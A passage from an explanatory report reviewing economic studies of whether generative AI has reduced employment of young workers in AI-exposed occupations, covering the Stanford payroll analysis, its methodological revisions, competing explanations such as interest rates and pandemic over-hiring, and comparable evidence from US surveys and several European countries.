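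ADP gives the Stanford lab both the data and financial support. It can review the paper only to protect confidential information. Outsiders cannot check the raw records, but the lab publishes results by occupation.

### How the 19% arises

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest.

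| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three less exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Two most exposed fifths, had they kept pace | 100 | 110 |

Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been had it grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

The number of exposed jobs that young people held fell by 11%. The shortfall is larger, at 19%, because it is measured against less exposed jobs, which grew by 10%, so it is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If the less exposed jobs had grown by 5%, the shortfall would have been 15%, with the same decline in exposed jobs.

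The exposed jobs made up about 57% of employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so their decline took about six percentage points off the age group's total employment. Growth in other jobs added back about four, leaving the total about 2% lower in June 2026. Employment grew in every older age group over the same period, by as much as 11% among workers aged 35 to 40.

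### Who lost ground, and how

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy. Employment in the whole panel rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But total employment is a poor measure of how young workers are faring. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and those in exposed jobs made up only about 4% of it. An 11% fall in employment in a group that size would lower total employment by less than half a percent.

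Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%, about as much as in less exposed jobs. In the panel that starts in 2018, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. At ages 26 to 30 the difference was five points, and in the older groups it was three points or less in either direction, all within the range of chance. The contrast between age groups helps rule out some explanations, because a fall in demand for customer service, for example, should affect 45-year-old representatives as well as 23-year-olds.

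The gap has widened steadily. The kept-pace shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. The economists counted a hire when a worker appeared on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappeared from it. Since 2022, both hires and separations have become rarer in exposed and less exposed jobs. Mass dismissals would have raised separations among young workers in exposed jobs. Instead, their separation rate fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed jobs, and the gap between the two groups came from hiring.

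A hiring slowdown shrinks this age group quickly even if nobody loses a job, because about a quarter of its members turn 26 each year and must be replaced by new workers. AI may therefore not be the cause, since any hiring freeze would have the same effect. A freeze might hit exposed jobs hardest because they more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. The economists reply that they see a similar gap between exposed and less exposed jobs among those that do not require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, whose hiring rates in the two groups of jobs are normally closer.

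The decline was largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. The economists used data from the Anthropic Economic Index to jointly estimate the effects of automating, complementary and total use of Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of automating use. The difference was about four points at ages 26 to 30 and less than one point for workers over 50. The figure for the youngest group was about eight points when estimated with newer records of Claude use, from September 2025 to April 2026.

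Complementary use of AI had no clear link with young workers' employment. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about two points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use. The evidence that complementary use protects jobs is therefore weaker than the evidence that automating use goes with fewer jobs. The measure is also crude because it ranks occupations by the *share* of their AI conversations that are complementary. In the March 2025 data, general maintenance workers ranked near the top, along with registered nurses and chief executives.

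Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Average pay could look stable only because firms that stop hiring juniors are left with better-paid staff, so the economists also looked separately at people who stayed in the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay rose slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young workers was not clearly related to exposure. Pay may have changed little because employers are slow to adjust it, or because AI raises wages in some jobs by taking over simple tasks and leaving more skilled work, while lowering them in others by taking over expert tasks. The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips, so they could miss pay cuts in jobs where overtime matters, as it does for many nurses.

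### Codified and tacit knowledge

AI may affect beginners first because they know mostly what they learned from books and courses. The August 2026 revision tests this idea. *Codified knowledge* is formal knowledge that people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. *Tacit knowledge* comes from practice and mentoring, such as knowing how to calm an angry customer. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge.

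The economists gave the descriptions of 7,514 job titles to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, which scored each from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and, separately, for tacit knowledge. They averaged the scores for each occupation and classed the occupation as high or low in each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations high in codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations high in tacit knowledge.

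The evidence only partly supports the idea. The result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of college graduates in an occupation, because the two measures largely overlap. The result for experienced workers and tacit knowledge still holds after the adjustment. The scores also depend on examples in the model's instructions. The economists listed medicine as codified and psychology, therapy and counselling as tacit, so the model was told in advance that a therapist's knowledge is tacit.

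If the idea is right, it is less comforting to a new therapist than to an experienced one. A counselling graduate has the textbook knowledge but lacks most of the rest, and needs a first job to learn it.

### From 13% to 19%

The headline figure has risen with each major version, but the versions did not measure the same thing.

| Version | Data up to | Headline | What the economists measured |
|---|---|---|---|
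| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Decline relative to less exposed jobs, adjusted for changes at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | The same |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Kept-pace shortfall, with no adjustment |

The shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 by the new measure. Two of the six percentage points in the rise from 13% to 19% therefore come from the change of measure, and the other four from a wider gap.

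Accounts of the figure often left out that it was relative. Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, described the first result as a 13% decline in employment, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported a decline relative to other jobs. Critics objected as soon as that version came out, according to Fortune (2026).

The earlier figures came from a regression that compares jobs within the same firm. Suppose a software company stops all hiring in 2023 because sales are poor. Most of its jobs are exposed to AI, so a simple count would show a loss of exposed jobs, even though the company treated all its jobs alike. The regression removes any change common to all of a firm's jobs in a given month and measures only whether its exposed jobs for young people shrank more than its least exposed ones.

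The economists say they switched to the simple measure because it "requires no modeling choices", and they report that the regression had become unstable. For the 2026 revision they improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles, and the estimates changed. The table gives the estimates in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

| Version and firms included | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
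|---|---|---|
| August 2025, mostly larger firms | −11.7 | −10.5 |
| August 2026, same selection rules | −5.3 (could be chance) | −12.8 |
| August 2026, nearly all firms the method allows | −6.8 | −11.3 |

The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, but the one for the most exposed fifth roughly halved. If exposure alone explained the decline, the most exposed jobs should have declined most, but within firms they did not. The within-firm decline in the most exposed fifth is about a third of the 19-point gap between occupations in the same years, although the two methods cover different sets of firms. Much of that gap may therefore reflect which firms young people in exposed jobs work for.

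But the regression can also remove some of AI's effect. If a call centre brings in AI agents and then stops hiring in every department, the whole freeze counts as a firm-wide change, and none of it appears in the estimated effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the within-firm estimates point in the same direction as the simple comparison but are less precise.

### Whether AI caused the gap

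Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. Other factors could also explain it. Interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, technology firms cut back after the pandemic, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. The economists adjusted for several such factors to see how much of the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths would remain.

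| Adjusted for | Gap at ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | 18 |
| Share of job adverts that offer remote work | 15 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17 |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | 9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and graduates together | 8 |

Accounting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference to the gap, although the interest-rate measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods production, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office jobs. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms reduces it slightly. The gap also appears with five other exposure measures, including the ability-based and Copilot scores.

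#### Education

Adjusting for education halves the gap to nine points, which is only weakly statistically significant. With all the adjustments together, the estimate is eight points, with a margin of error of about 11, so zero is well within the range. In the panel that starts in 2021, adjusting for education reduces the gap from 19 points to six, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The economists answer that AI may affect jobs through education. If AI replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for college education removes part of the effect they want to measure. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the effects of exposure and education are hard to separate. They therefore treat nine and 18 points as the ends of a range. They also note that, among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell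 in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, so a decline in what graduates learned during the pandemic cannot explain everything.

#### Trends before ChatGPT

Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, when people could do many of them from home. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took it below its 2018–2019 level.

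The economists argue that if the decline had only been a return to normal, it would have stopped in late 2022, when exposed occupations were back at their earlier position, but it continued for more than three years after that. This is a good argument against the boom as the only cause, but it does not show that anything new began with ChatGPT, because the decline averaged about five points a year both before and after November 2022. The fall was 13 points over a little under two and a half years before that month, and 17 points over a little more than three and a half years after it.

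In a February 2026 update to the lab's dashboard notes, the economists reported that with their broadest set of adjustments the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They wrote that something other than AI probably caused the earlier declines. The later timing would fit the spread of AI at work better than a sudden change in late 2022, when hardly any employer was using it.

#### National surveys

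The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew about two points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, compared with 13 points less in the ADP panel. The two-point gap could be due to chance. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the panel, barely changed the result.

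In professional services, information and finance, where many of the exposed office jobs are, the two sources agree closely, with gaps of 21 points in the survey and 23 at ADP's clients. They disagree most in education, health and public administration. The economists attribute part of the disagreement to a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey, which it made in 2024 after revising its immigration estimates. When they counted respondents without weights, the survey's overall gap grew from about two points to about five, still well short of 13. They accept that the size of the gap may be particular to ADP's clients, and that some young workers may have moved to firms outside the panel.

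The evidence that AI is one cause is mainly that employment fell most among the young and in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, a pattern that high interest rates or the after-effects of the pandemic would not obviously produce. Differences between states also fit this explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most for their size, and fell least in the states that use it least. Those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have. ADP's records are also anonymous, so the economists could not check which firms had adopted AI.

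### The dashboard after June 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the dashboard's charts every month, most recently on October 21, 2026. The dashboard uses a rolling five-year window of firms, which covered about 25,000 firms and 4.6 million workers at launch, so its figures may not match the paper's exactly. The lab writes that young workers' declines in exposed occupations "not only persist, but deepen", and that a faint version of the same pattern extends to workers up to age 34. But the lab used the same words in the July 22 version. The written findings include no shortfall figure for any month after June, so 19% remains the latest published figure.

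The dashboard also shows that, in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 4.5% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5% for men of the same age. Young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in less exposed jobs. The lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to occupation, because 65% of women in the sample work in the two most exposed fifths, compared with about half of men.

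### Health aides, nurses and therapists

Most care workers are in the less exposed occupations. The paper lists the 50 largest occupations in each fifth of AI exposure, and care and health jobs appear in all five.

| Fifth | Care and health jobs among the largest occupations |
|---|---|
| Least exposed | Home health aides, surgical technologists |
| Second | Nursing assistants, personal care aides, psychiatric technicians |
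| Third | Registered nurses, licensed practical nurses, mental health counsellors, mental health social workers |
| Fourth | Nurse practitioners, family doctors, health services managers |
| Most exposed | Medical secretaries, medical records technicians, patient representatives |

Registered nurses are the second-largest occupation in the third fifth of occupations ranked by AI exposure, so they and the counsellors are in the group that exposed jobs are compared with. If hospitals hire many young nurses because the population is ageing, the 19% shortfall grows even if nothing changes for young programmers. The ability-based score, which ranks psychologists and counsellors above software developers, would instead put therapists in the exposed group.

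Home health aides are the only care workers among the paper's case studies of single occupations. In the first version of the paper, their employment was steady or rising. By July 2026, employment had grown more among aides aged 22 to 25 than in any other age group, whereas among software developers and customer service representatives the youngest workers had lost the most. Low exposure does not guarantee growth, however. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, which includes many cleaners as well as aides, young women's employment fell by 3.6% over the latest year in the dashboard's figures, while young men's rose by 1.1%.

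The paper groups health with education and public administration, so it gives no separate result for hospitals and clinics. For the combined group, it compares employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in 2024 with 2022.

| Source | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| ADP panel | +15% | +7% |
| American Community Survey, official weights | −12% | +13% |
| American Community Survey, respondents counted without weights | +5% | +16% |

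At ADP's clients, young people's employment in this sector grew in both more and less exposed jobs, but more slowly in exposed jobs such as medical secretary. In the survey, exposed jobs did better than less exposed ones. Neither source shows exposed young workers in the sector losing jobs over those two years. However, the figures combine hospitals with schools and government offices, and they end before the most capable AI agents arrived.

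The records are a poor guide to psychotherapists in particular. They miss self-employed therapists, include few small clinics, and the main analysis leaves out part-time staff. Most US therapists also need a master's degree and supervised work before they can practise independently, so few are fully licensed by 25. A drop in openings for new therapists would show up mainly at ages 26 to 34, where the economists find a much weaker link between exposure and employment. Registered nurses can qualify in their early twenties, so the records would show a fall in hiring of new nurses much sooner.

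## The same question in other US and European data

The 19% shortfall comes from the clients of a single payroll company, and a national survey shows a smaller one. Economists have therefore looked for a shortfall in US government records, online résumés and the national registers of several European countries. Unlike the payroll records, some of these sources also show which employers use AI.

### Public US records

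Meng and Chen of New York University used two public sources for their November 2026 paper. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from administrative records, count private-sector jobs, hires and departures by industry, state and age. They don't include occupation, so Meng and Chen used the 2023 task ratings to score each industry by the average AI exposure of its occupations, and classed the top fifth as exposed. The Current Population Survey records occupation, but it includes few young workers in each one.

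Their main measure is a *triple difference*. It starts with the change over time in young workers' employment in exposed industries and subtracts the change for young workers in other industries. This removes anything that affected all young people alike, such as a smaller generation. Meng and Chen then do the same calculation for older workers and subtract the result, which removes anything that affected exposed industries at every age, such as a fall in advertising.

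The table compares workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44 in the 21 states whose records cover the 2001 downturn. The changes are in log points, so −0.143 is a fall of about 13%.

| Change in employment | 2001 downturn and aftermath | 2008–09 downturn and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
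| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

In the latest period, young workers' employment fell by 0.143 in exposed industries and rose by 0.082 elsewhere, a gap of −0.225. Older workers' employment rose by 0.023 in exposed industries and 0.069 elsewhere, a gap of −0.047. The difference between the two gaps is −0.178, which means exposed industries employed about 16% fewer young workers than they would have if the young workers' gap had been as small as the older workers'.

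The two earlier downturns produced contrasts of nearly the same size, and generative AI cannot have caused those. Young people seem to fare worse in these industries whenever hiring slows. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in 2001 and 2008–09, whereas after 2022 their employment rose slightly, though the rise was small enough to be due to chance. When Meng and Chen calculated the same contrast for 30 three-year windows outside the 2007–09 recession, nearly all the results lay between −0.084 and +0.083. The recent gap is about as large as those that followed recessions, although the US was not in recession after 2022.

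The contrast could still come from a slump in a few industries. To test this, Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure labels 999 times. When any industry could swap labels with any other, hardly any shuffle gave a contrast as large as the real one. When industries could swap only within the same broad sector, about 12% did. The records therefore cannot clearly separate the effect of exposure from the effect of working in a sector such as finance or professional services in those years.

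The household survey gives weaker support. In that survey, the contrast between workers aged 22 to 25 and those aged 30 to 49 was −0.127 for July 2025 to September 2026, relative to January to October 2022. It arose because young people's employment grew by about 8% in other occupations and older workers gained jobs in the exposed ones, while the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed. Before July 2025 the contrast was only −0.018, which could easily be chance, so the gap opened more than two years later in this survey than in the payroll records.

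The survey result also depends on how the data are weighted. The figure of −0.127 compares national totals, in which large occupations count for more than small ones. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the estimate shrank to −0.020, with a margin of error that includes zero. The result from the workforce indicators hardly changed under equal weighting, at −0.162. A few large occupations may produce most of the national survey result. The small combinations may also be too noisy to detect a change, since those in which the survey finds nobody drop out.

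### Hires, departures and unemployment

Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau used the same workforce indicators in *You're (not) Hired* (2026), so the two studies are not independent evidence. Tucker found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but remained stable in less exposed industries. Most of the decline came from fewer hires, and the pattern appeared in most sectors. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because employers had fewer young workers. For example, a firm that hires 35 people a year for a young staff of 88 has about the same hiring rate as one that hires 40 for a young staff of 100.

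Whether fewer hires or more departures caused the decline depends partly on how researchers count short-term workers. A temp who starts in January and leaves in February adds one hire and one departure to the quarter's records but does not change employment. Meng and Chen found that departures explained most of young workers' relative loss when they counted such workers, but hiring explained most of it when they counted only hires still on the payroll at the end of the quarter. The net loss was the same either way. The indicators also do not distinguish dismissals from resignations.

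The household survey follows the same people from month to month, so it can separate these routes better. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses the survey to study people aged 20 to 24. Young workers in the most exposed third of occupations had not become more likely to move from a job into unemployment. Unemployed people who had last worked in those occupations found jobs about as often as others did. The change was among people entering the labour force, such as new graduates, whose chance of going straight into a job in a highly exposed occupation had dropped by more than three percentage points since November 2023.

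Atkinson and Yamco also checked past business cycles and concluded that this was not a typical cyclical pattern. Meng and Chen's historical comparison suggests that it was, but they compared total employment, while Atkinson and Yamco looked at how often newcomers find a first job. Both results can be true if young workers usually lose existing jobs in recessions, while the recent slowdown mostly keeps them from getting hired.

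The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who used to wait tables and cannot find work as a programmer counts as an unemployed waiter, so unemployment rates by occupation can miss the people AI would affect first.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, compared young people by education instead. Its *Class of 2026* shows that graduates aged 22 to 27 work in occupations far more exposed to AI than those of people the same age without a four-year degree. On a scale where the average occupation scores 0, graduates average 1.00 and non-graduates −0.61. If AI were behind the weak job market, graduates' unemployment should have risen faster. But it rose by a similar amount in both groups over the past two to three years, so the institute concluded that AI was probably not the main cause.

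This is good evidence against a large effect on graduates as a whole, but weaker evidence against a small one, because a general slowdown could raise unemployment everywhere and hide an extra loss in a few occupations. Graduates who miss out on office jobs may also take jobs in shops and restaurants, which would spread the unemployment to people without degrees. But the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not need a degree has risen only slightly in three years, so this has probably not happened on a large scale. Even so, the unemployment rate for new graduates rose 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

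### US firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is a more direct test than comparing occupations, because an exposed job at a firm without AI should be safe, at least at first.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, combined LinkedIn résumés of about 66 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms with almost 200 million job adverts. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI once it had advertised for somebody to bring the technology into its own work. They used a keyword search to find possible adverts and a language model to check each one. By March 2025 they had found 10,433 adopters, which made up fewer than 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

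From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at AI adopters and other firms. From early 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept to its earlier trend. A triple difference comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also gave about 9%, so a slump that hit all of a firm's staff cannot explain the result. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Separations among their junior staff also fell, and tasks that AI can do became less common in their adverts for junior posts.

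The fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over, since it is cheaper not to hire a junior than to dismiss one later. They cannot test this with their data. If they are right, some of the lost openings could return at firms that overestimated the technology. Their definition of AI adoption also misses firms whose staff use chatbots without any official project. These firms are counted in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

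Firms that adopt AI differ from others in ways that adverts do not reveal, so economists would prefer firms to adopt it at random. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses something close to random adoption. It studies GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and explains code, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of US programmers. At firms this large, legal, security and purchasing staff must approve such a tool before developers can install it. All the firms already stored their code on GitHub and had a schedule of contract reviews, fixed before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. Firms with an early review could approve Copilot then with little extra effort. The review dates were unrelated to hiring plans, so comparing firms with early and late reviews is similar to running a randomised experiment.

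A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for one, and it hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect on those firms must have been much larger than the average. Raymond and Dillon estimate that those firms hired 29% fewer technical staff, about 39 a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers did not fall. Firms did become choosier about experienced recruits, who had about 1.3 more years of experience than before.

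The firms did not dismiss more people, and total technical headcount did not change within the year. The average firm had about 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter came to less than 0.2% of its staff. This could explain why total employment looks healthy while new graduates struggle.

Two checks support the result. The review dates had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot existed, or on accountant hiring afterwards. The study covers only large firms and programming, where people use AI most. Displaced applicants may have found jobs at smaller companies. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

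Simple comparisons of firms that use Copilot with firms that don't can give the opposite answer. Meng and Chen cite Baird and colleagues, who found that Copilot adoption was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. In Raymond and Dillon's data, early adopters were already hiring more people before Copilot went on sale, which may explain this result, since their growth can look like an effect of AI.

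### Denmark, its neighbours and France

Denmark has the most detailed European evidence, because researchers there can link surveys to government records of every employee's pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks, lawyers and teachers, but no nurses or therapists. They then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

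Denmark had the same pattern as the US, with falling employment of early-career workers in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Total hours there did not differ by more than 2%, and the share of early-career workers did not differ by more than a third of a percentage point. Hiring and departures did not differ either.

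Humlum and Vestergaard used these limits to calculate the most of the decline that AI could explain. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. If that had cut the early-career share at each one by a third of a percentage point, the national share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. It fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8%, so chatbots could account for less than a quarter of the decline.

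In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had produced. This is one reason the time saved did not lead to job losses. Almost all (97.7%) said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

The Danish and US results conflict less than they seem to. A Danish employer that encourages chatbots may only have sent a memo, whereas the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study generally bought Copilot for most of their technical staff. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before agents could do long tasks alone. And the Danish comparison would miss hiring freezes by employers who expected AI to improve, if they froze hiring whether or not they used chatbots yet. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility, and Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect this behaviour in the US.

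*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) applies the payroll study's within-firm design to records of Sweden's whole workforce. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer. On the same measure, employment fell by 4.9% at ages 26 to 30 and rose by 1.3% among workers over 50. The average effect for the youngest group since ChatGPT's release was only about 1%, because nearly all of the decline came in 2024 and 2025.

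The Swedish figures need some caution because exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT. For the youngest groups, though, the earlier trend was upwards, so it does not explain the later fall. Lodefalk and colleagues do not observe which employers use AI. Swedish employment law also gives employers reason to let newer staff go first when they cut jobs, which could produce a similar age pattern without AI.

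Other Nordic countries show little or no effect. In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) repeated the main analyses of the US payroll study with data on Finland's whole population. They found no systematic job losses linked to AI exposure and attributed the employment trends to changes in the size of age groups.

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector employees in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed fifth. Some exposed occupations, such as software development, had lost young workers, but the estimate for young people across the whole most exposed fifth was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. A study limited to programmers and customer service staff can therefore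 find a decline that disappears when all exposed occupations are included. Low AI use does not explain the absence of a gap, because Norwegians are among the heaviest users in the world.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) compared the US with the European Union and found that early-career employment fell in both after 2022, with larger relative declines in more exposed groups. The Danish study shows that such declines can occur without being larger at employers that use AI. Hernæs and Kostøl also report that Klein Teeselink found slightly lower employment at more exposed UK firms, mostly in junior and high-paid positions.

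According to Meng and Chen, Palladino and colleagues found that in highly exposed jobs in France, fewer young workers were hired into permanent contracts and fewer of their contracts were terminated. This resembles the US pattern, in which employers hire fewer young people but do not dismiss more. A general hiring slowdown would produce the same result. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) still describes the net effect on jobs as uncertain.

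### Interest rates, over-hiring and a weak economy

Central banks raised interest rates sharply from 2022. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms expand less and hire fewer people. The Swedish central bank first raised its rate in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so Lodefalk and colleagues could check which event came before the fall in job adverts. Using 4.6 million adverts, they found that adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise. They fell by a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, but this second fall could be due to chance. When occupations are ranked by the 2023 task ratings instead of a Swedish exposure index, the timing of the fall shifts closer to ChatGPT's release.

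In the US, Tucker estimated that interest-rate surprises up to 2023 could explain at most a quarter of young workers' relative decline in exposed industries, and could not explain the sudden drop in hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior staff at AI adopters react more strongly to rate changes than juniors elsewhere. Meng and Chen's measure of sensitivity to interest rates was too weak to rule out an effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that interest rates also cannot easily explain why the gap in the payroll records kept widening long after rates had peaked. Overall, rates probably explain much of the early drop in adverts and less of the later gap between young and older workers.

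Many technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people worked, shopped and entertained themselves online, and then cut back. This explanation fits the data better. At firms that did not adopt Copilot during Raymond and Dillon's study, monthly hiring still fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that changes common to the whole occupation account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. Studies that compare exposed with less exposed occupations may therefore attribute to AI a downturn that would have happened without it.

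In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet make a similar argument from job adverts. According to a summary in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), adverts for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since their peak in spring 2022. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior adverts should have fallen faster. A freeze on all hiring would still hurt young people most, because employment in their age group depends on a constant supply of new recruits. Google sells AI, so its economists have an interest in this conclusion, which also conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that juniors lost ground only at firms that adopted AI.

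Trends that began before ChatGPT also weaken the case that AI caused the decline. In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono (2026) tested Norwegian data using a false, earlier date for AI's arrival. For most age groups, the false date gave a larger effect than the real one, so at least part of the decline after 2022 continued an older trend. Tucker found some evidence of shifts in the US around the start of the pandemic, and considers remote work and rising education levels as possible causes.

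A generally weak economy would explain why unemployment rose for young people with and without degrees, but it explains less well which ages and occupations were affected. In 2001 and 2008–09, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but this time they did not. Raymond and Dillon's comparison also controls for the state of the economy, because early and late firms faced the same conditions, and openings for junior engineers still fell.

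AI has therefore very probably reduced junior hiring in programming at large firms. It is much less certain that AI has done so in other professions, because no study outside programming has equally strong causal evidence, and the Danish study, which covers ten other occupations, found no effect up to the end of 2024.

### Total unemployment and layoff counts

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is less than half a percentage point above the rate when ChatGPT came out. A rate this low rules out mass unemployment caused by AI, but the rate would hardly change even if AI had caused the whole gap for young workers. Atkinson and Yamco calculated that if every young person missing from highly exposed jobs by September 2025 had become unemployed, total unemployment would have risen by only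 0.1 percentage points, because people aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force. Some of the missing young people will have taken other jobs or stayed in education, so they would not count as unemployed.

Employers also blame few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

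The count could be too high or too low. A chief executive explaining job cuts to investors may cite AI, which sounds like progress, instead of falling sales or overhiring in 2021. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI has not taken over their work. Other employers may keep quiet about AI to avoid angering staff or customers. Even an honest manager cannot know how many people the firm would have employed without AI.

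Layoff counts also miss jobs that employers never fill. In Raymond and Dillon's study, firms that adopted Copilot because of an early review hired 29% fewer technical staff, but departures did not rise, so these firms would add little or nothing to Goldman's total. If AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring, as most of the US studies suggest, layoff counts would stay low even while openings for beginners disappeared.

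AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, employs 319,000 more people than it would have if its earlier trend had continued. This figure can't simply be set against the 208,000 layoffs, because it counts jobs that exist now, while the layoffs are a total over three and a half years, and many of the people laid off will have found new work since. The new jobs also go to different people, since a 23-year-old who cannot find a first job in marketing is unlikely to become an electrician.

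## Employment in health care since 2022

US health care has kept adding jobs while young workers have lost ground in office work exposed to AI. Private employers in health care and social assistance, which includes child care and home help for older and disabled people, had about 21 million jobs in November 2022. They had 24.0 million in October 2026, about 15% of all US payroll jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly report *The Employment Situation* (2026). Total employment rose by a little over five million in the same period, so this sector supplied more than half of the growth.

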